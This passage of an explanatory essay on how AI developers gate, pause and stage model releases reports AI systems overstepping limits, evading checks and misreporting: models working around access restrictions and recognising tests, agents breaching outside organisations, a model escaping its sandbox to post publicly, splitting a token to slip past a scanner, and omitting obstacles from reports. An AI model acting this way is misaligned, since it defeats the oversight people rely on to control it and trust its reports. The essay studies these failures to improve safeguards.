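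Some proposals would give the choice to public authorities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests borrowing from insurance, since the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Estimating the cost of a given scenario doesn't require a record of past attacks, but it also doesn't show how likely the scenario is.

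People accept rates of catastrophe in other fields, but error budgets can't apply to catastrophes from AI because no one can measure the rate and no body is entitled to choose an acceptable one. Measurement seems the harder gap to close. A legislature could appoint a body next year to set the rate. If that body borrowed the upper British nuclear figure and allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, checking that limit by counting catastrophes would take about 30,000 years of operation without one. The body would have to rely on arguments about how the safeguards work, such as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

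### Google's turn to hazard analysis

Google's engineers faced a similar problem with privacy and data loss. Jeffrey Snover, a distinguished engineer there, recalled in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that Treynor Sloss had challenged him to balance reliability and innovation "without the loss". Falzone and Treynor Sloss looked beyond the old methods partly because Google's systems had become too complex for diagrams that trace each request from one component to the next. They also reasoned that postmortems teach engineers about past failures, which is of limited use for preventing a failure that has never happened.

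They adopted STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT in the early 2000s. STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Theo Klein, a reliability engineer on Google Maps, illustrated this with a butter knife and an electrical outlet. Both are very reliable, but a curious person who puts them together gets hurt.

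Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such accidents in advance. They begin with a loss they want to prevent and work back to the hazard states that could lead to it. A hazard state is a condition of the whole system in which bad luck would be enough to cause the loss. They then list the system's controls, ask how each could be unsafe, and trace the possible causes, including wrong information reaching whoever or whatever operates the control.

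An outage at Google in 2021 shows why the information a program receives matters. Google had a program that reduced a service's quota of computing resources when the service seemed to be using less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. When the quota fell, a significant outage followed. Engineers had paid much more attention to the program's calculations than to the measurements it received.

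STPA recognizes four ways in which a control can be unsafe. Applied to a safety classifier, they might look like this:

| How the control goes wrong | Example for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| It does not act when it should | A dangerous request goes through |
| It acts wrongly or inadequately | It blocks a harmless medical question |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It stops an answer after the user has read most of it |
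| It stops too soon or continues too long | It checks the start of a long conversation and ignores the rest |

Engineers can then look for possible causes of each of these, such as a new app whose requests never reach the classifier. This is a hazard state, in which nobody has been harmed yet and the team has time to find and close the gap. Although the eventual harm can't have an error budget, time spent in a hazard state can, because engineers can detect, measure and end it. The classifier coverage objective in the previous section is a budget of this kind.

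Klein said that probability is contentious among safety specialists, partly because it is very hard to estimate without many samples. His team ranks the scenarios it finds by how many ways each could happen and, more importantly, by how much prevention would cost. It has also shortened the method, usually stopping after about 20% of a full analysis because it has found so much by then. On a system that processes road closures for Google Maps, five engineers found seven design flaws in about 27 hours, including the time to correct them in the design document. Klein, who describes himself as a convert to the method, cited this as evidence of its value.

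Snover contrasted this approach with the stricter version taught at MIT and used for nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, which requires solving every identified problem. Google found that impractical for commercial software. But a team that skips a repair because it costs too much has accepted a risk, as it would with an error budget, without quantifying it. For a model that could help someone kill many people, the stricter version looks like the better fit. Even that version can address only scenarios that someone has thought of, and it is hardest to apply to the model itself, because no engineer wrote a design for its reasoning.

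### Accepting more false alarms

Another way to limit a harm with no acceptable rate is to shift errors toward a kind that people can accept. A safety classifier makes two kinds of mistake, missing dangerous requests and blocking harmless ones. Suppose that a miss costs $C_m$ on average and a wrongly blocked request costs $C_b$. If a request has probability $p$ of being dangerous, blocking it costs less on average when

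$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, which means it will also block a great many harmless ones.

Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. At the end of that month, as the model was about to return from a suspension, the company described a "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers. The classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful or that could serve either attackers or defenders. They also deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected the false alarms to frustrate users, but judged them worthwhile to make the model's other abilities widely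 available.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak may get past the classifier but reach only the harmless material inside the margin. A more serious one has to get through the margin and the ambiguous cases before it reaches the material Anthropic most wants to block.

A hypothetical example shows how many false alarms a wider safety margin can add. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and catches 90% of dangerous ones, which means 10,000 false alarms and one miss a day. With a wider margin, it blocks 2% of harmless requests and catches 99% of dangerous ones. Misses fall to one every ten days, but false alarms rise to 200,000 a day. The wider margin therefore adds roughly 210,000 false alarms for each additional dangerous request it catches.

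Anthropic went even further with biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. A less capable Claude model answered the blocked queries. After rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, Anthropic reported in August that switches to the less capable model had fallen by about 85% in its testing. Questions about symptoms and lab results now usually reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model.

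False alarms meet the assumptions of an error budget much better than misses do. They are frequent, the user usually still gets some answer, and the harm falls mainly on the developer and its customers. A team can review a sample of blocked requests, estimate the share that were harmless and set an objective for it. The harm isn't always small, since a defender who can't get help with a vulnerability may leave it open. And if the team exceeds its false alarm budget, the quickest way to get back within it is to block less, which can also let more dangerous requests through.

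With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the drop came from more precise classifiers, and part from a decision to let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Better precision reduces false alarms without reducing safety, while permitting more tasks changes which risks the company accepts. The 60% figure combines both effects, and Anthropic gave no miss rate alongside it, so customers can't tell whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

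## Release gates and freezes

A release gate is a check that a new version has to pass before any user receives it. For the price service, the gate is a set of automatic tests, and a single wrong price stops the release. AI developers also test before launch, but most of their tests produce a score instead of a pass or fail, so someone has to decide what score is bad enough to stop a launch.

### Checks before launch

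OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was checking new versions of ChatGPT's models at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. Each one combined many adjustments to post-training, which engineers often tested one at a time before merging them. Separate tests can't show how adjustments interact, and ten adjustments already make 45 pairs, so the checks on the merged model matter most. These were the main ones:

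| Check | What OpenAI examined | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed prompts for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | A stand-in for how useful people would find the model |
| Hands-on trials | How the model felt to experienced model designers who talked to it at length | A judgment that good test scores could outweigh |
| Safety evaluations | Responses to malicious users, and to questions about subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
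| Frontier risk tests | Whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Part of the safety checks, for the most capable models |
| Red teaming | What internal and outside testers could make the model do by attacking it | Part of the safety checks, for the most capable models and risky new products |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False statements and misleading behavior | Mostly tracked progress |

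When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, its last check before full release was a small A/B test on live users. The checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with deliberate misuse and did much less to protect ordinary users from false or flattering answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update, which flattered users, and withdrew it within days. The company then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could measure them only indirectly and the A/B test looked good.

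Thresholds for blocking a release are difficult to set. Blocking every release that scores worse on any test would stop most of them. If a team runs 20 independent tests, and each has a 5% chance of showing a decline when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A workable rule therefore has to allow some decline, and the team needs to decide how much before it sees the scores. Otherwise, people who want to launch can argue that any particular drop is small enough.

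Test scores are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), describes a test of how OpenAI's models respond to an access restriction. GPT-6 Sol, for paying ChatGPT users, worked around the restriction 28% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna, for free users, did so 15.9% of the time. Both did better than their GPT-5.6 predecessors, but OpenAI cautioned that the models increasingly recognize tests. Many justified a forbidden action by noting that the environment was artificial. Most often, they mistook an ordinary restriction for a planted attack and ignored it. The real rate could be lower than 28% if the models take restrictions more seriously in real use, or higher if they behave well in other tests only because they know they are being watched.

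### Two versions of GPT-6 Luna

Luna shows how a gate works when a release improves one behavior and worsens others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date its release on the Free and Go plans to October 8. The new model made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna on nearly every measure, but it was wordier. On one set of health questions, its average answer grew from 2,920 to 5,289 characters. Its score on a test of whether the model lets teenagers become emotionally dependent on it also fell, from 0.927 to 0.734, 华尔街见闻 reported.

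OpenAI replaced this version on October 29. It wanted more concise answers and less flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* The replacement went to free users, Go users and people using ChatGPT without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only after using up their GPT-6 allowance.

The company published test results in an addendum to Luna's system card, the safety report that accompanies each model. Infobae (2026) reported these scores, several of them from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions:

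| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

Some of these drops are larger than they look. On HealthBench Consensus, the gap to a perfect score grew by a third, from 5.0 to 6.7 points. The 3.05-point drop on MentalHealthBench is probably not due to chance. OpenAI gave a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new score. If the old score had the same standard error and the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, less than half the drop.

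Factual errors also rose on all six of OpenAI's measures. If the measures were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, all six would rise by chance only one time in 64, but measures that share questions or graders tend to move together. OpenAI showed these error rates only in a chart. They were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

A blocking rule would have stopped the update on factual errors, and probably on health, if it had compared the update with the version in service. If it had used the August model for comparison instead, the update would have passed on factual errors. The August model was itself a considerable improvement. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

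Comparing a new version with an old baseline lets a developer lose most of a recent improvement without breaking the rule. Comparing it with the current version prevents that, but small permitted declines can add up. If each update could score one point lower than the last, and updates came every 22 days as Luna's did, the model could lose about 16 points in a year without failing the check. A fixed target, like Google's objectives, would prevent this drift, though someone would have to justify the number.

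Blocking the update would also have kept the more flattering version in service. Flattery is a personality problem, so, like hallucination, it belongs on the list of blocking concerns. OpenAI had good reason to reduce it. On October 14 Arizona's attorney general sued the company, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable in order to hold users' attention. Tom's Guide also cites a Stanford study that found 11 models sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did.

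Published scores measure the losses, but according to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed noted that OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results for flattery. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the gain justified the losses. OpenAI also had options between releasing and blocking, such as spending longer on training or continuing to send health questions to the October 7 version, much as Anthropic sent biology questions to a less capable model. That routing requires a classifier that recognizes health questions, and people often bring up symptoms in the middle of a conversation about something else.

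In May 2025, OpenAI promised to consider hallucination a blocking concern but set no threshold, so almost any release is compatible with the promise. OpenAI could have considered the increase in hallucination and found it acceptable.

OpenAI has widened its testing since then. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October 7 versions, includes sections on mental health, hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users.

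More testing hasn't clearly led to more blocked releases. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* for its next flagship models on November 17, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of the results. OpenAI found that the models had become easier to jailbreak and then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, a form of deception, and OpenAI released them with that fault.

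Personality problems seem even less likely to delay a launch. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that there was more to do to make the models nice to work with and that upcoming releases would prioritize it. On this evidence, jailbreak resistance works somewhat like a gate at OpenAI, while the company still tracks most other behavior and improves it later.

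### How a release freeze works

A gate stops one release, while a release freeze temporarily stops all of them. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze on new features the standard response when a run of bad releases exceeds the error budget, but also a last resort. Thurgood's sample policy also calls halting change undesirable, and says a freeze should let a team concentrate on reliability, not punish it.

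The freeze covers changes to data as well as code, so a team that adopted the policy for a chatbot would have to include new model weights. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural mistake used up the error budget. It may continue working on features if the cause was a company-wide network fault, or if it was a fault in another team's service and that team has already frozen its releases.

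Anyone with the request counts can calculate when the freeze ends, so nobody has to judge whether the service is trustworthy again. Suppose one outage on March 1 uses 150% of the four-week error budget and nothing else fails. The outage counts against the budget until it is more than four weeks old, so releases resume around March 29.

Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, unlike error budgets, depend on what tests show a model could do rather than on failures that have already happened, so they can stop a release before anyone is hurt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organization METR, compared three early frameworks, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards weren't good enough for the risks. Old failures drop out of a four-week error budget, but a dangerous ability doesn't go away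 with time, so the halt lasts until someone judges the safeguards sufficient.

The people who make that judgment mostly work for the developer. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee. Google DeepMind relied on internal safety councils. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board. Thurgood's policy also leaves the final decision to an executive, but only when people disagree about how to calculate the error budget or what actions the policy requires.

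### Pauses in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it loosened this rule in February 2026. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic wrote both versions of the policy, so it could drop the old pledge when it chose.

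A serious argument for the change is that if one developer stops while a less careful rival continues, the rival's model may reach the public first and the world may be no safer. But the exception makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when every developer is under the most pressure to release early. An error budget policy with the same exception would lift the freeze whenever a competitor was about to launch a feature.

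In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

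At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, in which its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network, where a model practices tasks and receives scores. This was again the company's own decision, and it stopped only part of the training.

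These pauses applied to training because the damage had occurred before release. Ordinary software seldom harms outsiders while its developers are still building it, so a freeze on releases is usually enough. An agent with network access can cause harm during evaluation or training, before a launch gate applies.

In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the closest case to what OpenAI promised in May 2025, because the problem was the model's behavior. But news of it came from a press report, and OpenAI again made the decision itself.

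OpenAI did not freeze releases when it shelved Astra. It began rolling out GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, according to its release notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. This approach makes sense if the fault was limited to one model, but it is riskier if the fault came from training methods that the other models share. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. After its release, though, thezvi reported that it often went beyond what users had asked for.

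The law limits these choices only a little. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It says that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further than the law requires. The governance framework covers OpenAI's publicly deployed models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. It is less clear how far it applies to a model that misbehaves during training.

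### Safety cases

A safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is a different basis for release decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases, while the debate about using them for frontier AI is still new.

A safety case differs from a gate mainly in what happens by default. A model that faces a set of blocking tests is released unless it fails one, whereas a developer using a safety case must explain why the model is safe enough to release. A danger that nobody thought to test for passes through the gate unnoticed, but a reviewer of a safety case can at least ask which part of the argument rules it out.

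Consider a model that works as a coding agent for paying customers. Its developer might claim that the agent won't do serious damage by exceeding its authority, and support that with three narrower claims:

- The model rarely tries to exceed its authority. The evidence would be its scores on tests with access restrictions.
- When it does try, the isolated environment it works in and the software that monitors it stop the attempt. Red teamers could provide the evidence by trying to break out.
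- The model behaves in these tests as it does with customers.

OpenAI's published results cast doubt on all three claims. GPT-6 Sol got around restrictions 28% of the time. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests, which is the most damaging finding because the evidence for the other two claims comes from tests. If the two doubts are independent, a reviewer who is 90% sure that the monitors work and 90% sure that the tests resemble real use should be only about 81% sure of both.

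Some developers already require something similar in particular cases. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Such a case still needs a competent reviewer with the power to refuse, because a developer that approves its own case can decide how binding it is.

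A safety case also holds only for the system and the use it describes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats deployment as release to certain users or application to certain tasks, and distinguishes access through an API from publishing the model's weights. An argument that relies on monitoring fails once anyone can download the weights and run the model unmonitored. A safety case may also fail when the model changes. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna after about three weeks, so a safety case for Luna would have needed new evidence about that often.

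## Releasing to a few users first

AI developers use terms such as "staged release" and "phased approach" for two practices with different purposes. In a staged public rollout, the developer starts with a small random share of users. With vetted access, the developer picks particular organizations, checks them, and gives them the model before a public release or instead of one.

### Accidents and misuse

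Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and its next version has a fault that gives dangerous health advice to one user in 10,000 each week. If everyone gets the new version at once, 120,000 people receive the bad advice in the first week, compared with 1,200 if only a random 1% of users get it. A random 1% also resembles the whole user base, so the team sees the fault among the kinds of people it would affect later.

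That share includes attackers. If one user in 100,000 wants help with a cyberattack, a 1% rollout gives the new model to about 120 of them. If the developer assigns each account at random, an attacker who opens 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting the new model on at least one. A staged rollout therefore does little against misuse, where a single success can be enough.

Vetted access keeps out almost all of these people, but it is a poor way to find accidents because the chosen users aren't typical. Security engineers who scan code with a model won't learn that it flatters lonely people or gives teenagers bad advice about medication.

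### From staff to everyone

A staged rollout of a chatbot might follow the plan below. The group sizes are based on an assumed 1.2 billion weekly users. The soak periods (the fixed times the new version must run at each stage) are illustrative.

| Stage | People with the new version | Soak period | Exit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A few thousand | A week, so that long tasks can finish | No serious incident without an explanation |
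| Opt-in testers | 100,000 | A week, to include a weekend | No new kind of serious failure in their reports |
| 1% of users | 12 million | Three days, so that people return to old conversations | Errors, speed, refusals and complaints close to those of the old version |
| 10% of users | 120 million | A week, to include the busiest hours | The same comparison for each major language and subject |
| Everyone | 1.2 billion | None | Monitoring continues, with the old version ready to return |

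Soak periods exist because some faults take time to appear. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in March 2026 affected only sessions that users had left idle for more than an hour, so a half-hour stage could not have revealed it. As with a release gate, the team should write each exit test before seeing the results.

Rollouts vary in length and in who gets access first. Google (2026) allowed up to 15 days for a July update to the program that gives business customers early access to Gemini features, in which the main visible change was a new label. Google first released Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks for users, to trusted testers and, in a beta, to adult subscribers to its most expensive plan in the United States. Beta users tend to be enthusiasts, and this beta excluded teenagers, so a fault that mainly harms teenagers, such as the emotional dependence that OpenAI tests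 for, might not show until a much later stage.

In a service with 1.2 billion users, a 1% stage exposes 12 million people. A team could add an earlier stage at 0.01%, which would still expose 120,000.

The number exposed also depends on how the team draws the 1%. If each user sends ten requests a week and the software picks 1% of *requests* at random, the chance that a given user meets the new version at least once in a week is

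$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

which is about 115 million people instead of 12 million. Assigning users rather than requests avoids this. It also prevents the model from changing in the middle of a conversation, which would make a fault hard to trace to either version.

How much harm a small stage prevents depends on how the team discovers the fault. If an automatic alarm sounds after a day regardless of the stage's size, releasing to 1% of users cuts the harm a hundredfold. But suppose a fault harms one user in a million each week, and nobody recognizes the pattern until 100 people have complained. If every victim complains, that takes about 14 hours at full release and more than eight weeks at 1%, and 100 people are harmed either way. In practice, the three-day soak at 1% would end after about five cases, and the team would move to the next stage without knowing about the fault.

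### Staff as the first users

Ordinary software companies give new versions to their staff first because little can go wrong. If a pricing service shows an employee the wrong price, she reports it and no customer notices. But internal use of an agent with tools and network access is already a deployment, because the agent acts on real systems.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model the company had built that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored their use of it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

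In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, was supposed to block outside access. After about an hour, the model found a vulnerability in the sandbox and posted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

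In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it did this to get past the scanner. Because each step could pass as harmless, checking individual actions was the wrong approach.

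OpenAI paused internal access and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which earlier versions had done badly. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When it does, the user reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue. The user knows the task best, but also wants it finished and may have seen several false alarms that day.

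To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI gave no catch rates, and it drew the situations from failures it already knew about, so the replay provides little evidence of how well the safeguards catch new ones. After the replay, the company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

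OpenAI considers this a success for gradual deployment, with some justification, since a small monitored group exposed behaviors that its tests before internal use had missed. But the model broke out of its sandbox and published something on the internet at the stage with the fewest users. The number of users is a poor measure of an agent's exposure, which depends more on what the agent can reach and how long it runs. Both may be greatest inside the developer, where staff work close to unreleased models, source code and each other's machines. In another case that the tests missed, the model tried and failed to get into other OpenAI employees' machines.

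Rollout plans do not normally include testing as a stage, but after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI also paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a narrower, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. This was in effect a staged rollout to the company's own researchers, organized by type of work instead of by user group.

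According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google gave its internal teams a version of Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, without the cybersecurity guardrails in the customer version. By the time Google announced the model on September 30, Argon agents had changed how Google's data centers use memory, freeing more than 300 tebibytes. Other agents were rewriting over 800,000 lines of code for the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. The new code still had to pass audits, emulation tests and review before going into use. Checking an agent's code like any other release limits the damage from bad code, but it doesn't cover what the agent does on the network while writing it.

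### Vetted access in 2026

In 2019, OpenAI made an early attempt to limit misuse through a staged release because it worried that people would use its GPT-2 language model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February and progressively larger ones until the full model came out in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited the abilities available rather than who could use them, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn a version that turned out to be dangerous.

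The 2026 programs limit who gets access. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and over 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. In the same week, OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

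By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. Each had to meet security requirements first. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and thought some could release them without safeguards against misuse.

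A week later, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small number of Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. The vetted program continued because Fable 5's safeguards withheld the cybersecurity abilities that partners wanted. Anthropic divided its newest model the same way in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. Unlike a staged rollout, which ends when everyone has the new version, vetted access to a dangerous ability may be permanent.

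OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on September 1 that the model would come out soon, with its most advanced cybersecurity features limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders afterward through its Daybreak Blue program.

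Google's restricted period for Argon was much shorter. Members of its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders got the model first, and developers and paying subscribers got it 13 days later, on October 13, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*. The cheaper subscription costs $20 a month in the US, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Charging for access limits demand on the servers but does not vet users, so from October 13 Google depended on the public version's guardrails to prevent misuse. The specialized cybersecurity version stayed with Fairwind, which Google planned to open to hundreds of new partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

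Thirteen days is a short head start for patching vulnerabilities. Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide, but Help Net Security noted that the company did not say whether anyone had patched it. Anthropic considers patching the bottleneck because its models find flaws faster than people can verify, disclose and repair them.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

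Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes how Google vets applicants through background checks on their security history and record of ethical operations. Members must use strong authentication for each user, give access only to their own security teams, and track how those employees use the model. They may not share or resell access. They may simulate attacks or take malware apart, but only for defense or academic research.

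These terms matter more as a program grows. Suppose each member independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking access to the model, through a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39% with 50 members and 87% with 200.

Keeping the program small also leaves out many organizations that could use the tools. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations will need the most advanced cyber tools, so the roughly 200 in Glasswing in June were at most about one in a thousand. A large bank is more likely to be among them than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. Anthropic has since let customers on its Enterprise plans run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their own code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of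 Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Because this limits what customers can do with the model as well as who can use it, Anthropic can admit many more organizations without giving each one an open-ended hacking tool.

Developers also need to watch what vetted users do. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some security customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing. Those in its verification program can keep these agreements for Mythos 5.2 until a new system for monitoring data in their own storage is ready. Until then, Anthropic has to rely more heavily on its initial check of these customers.

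Finally, the company that vets applicants also sells the product. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. A developer has commercial reasons to admit large customers quickly and to call a limited launch a safety measure when servers are also scarce. The restriction can still be worthwhile, but outsiders could judge it more easily if developers published their admission criteria and the number of applicants they reject.

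### Harms that a small release misses

Some harms develop too slowly for any rollout to catch. A person may take months to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or to lose a skill by delegating it. Argon went from vetted partners to paying users in 13 days, and OpenAI replaced its first GPT-6 Luna after about three weeks. A soak period long enough to reveal a harm that takes six months to develop would last longer than many models stay in use.

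Other harms appear only when many people use the new version. For example, a fault might occur when two agents running the new version interact, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. Because both sides must have the new version, a 1% rollout produces only one in 10,000 of the encounters that a full release would, and a 10% rollout produces one in 100. Volunteers who maintain free software might also cope with vulnerability reports from a few hundred organizations, but fall behind when millions of people can generate them.

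An attacker who discovers a jailbreak during the 1% stage also has good reason to save it for later, since using it early could alert the developer while the old version is still available and the new one is easy to withdraw. Vetted access gives even less warning, because members typically use a version with fewer safeguards and so don't test the ones the public will face. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its safeguards, to the public on the same day that it released Mythos 5 to partners. Within three days, the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models after the government imposed export controls. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could do everything the report described. Unlike the researchers, a criminal with a better jailbreak would have reason to hide it.

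## Comparing a new model with the old one on live traffic

In the rollout plan above, the new version may leave the 1% stage once its errors, speed, refusals and complaints are close to those of the old version. Canary analysis is the procedure for deciding what "close" means and checking it on live traffic. It works well for faults that are common and easy to count. But in April 2025, a new model at OpenAI did better than the old one in a comparison of this kind because its flattery improved the numbers being measured. The company withdrew the model within days.

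### The procedure

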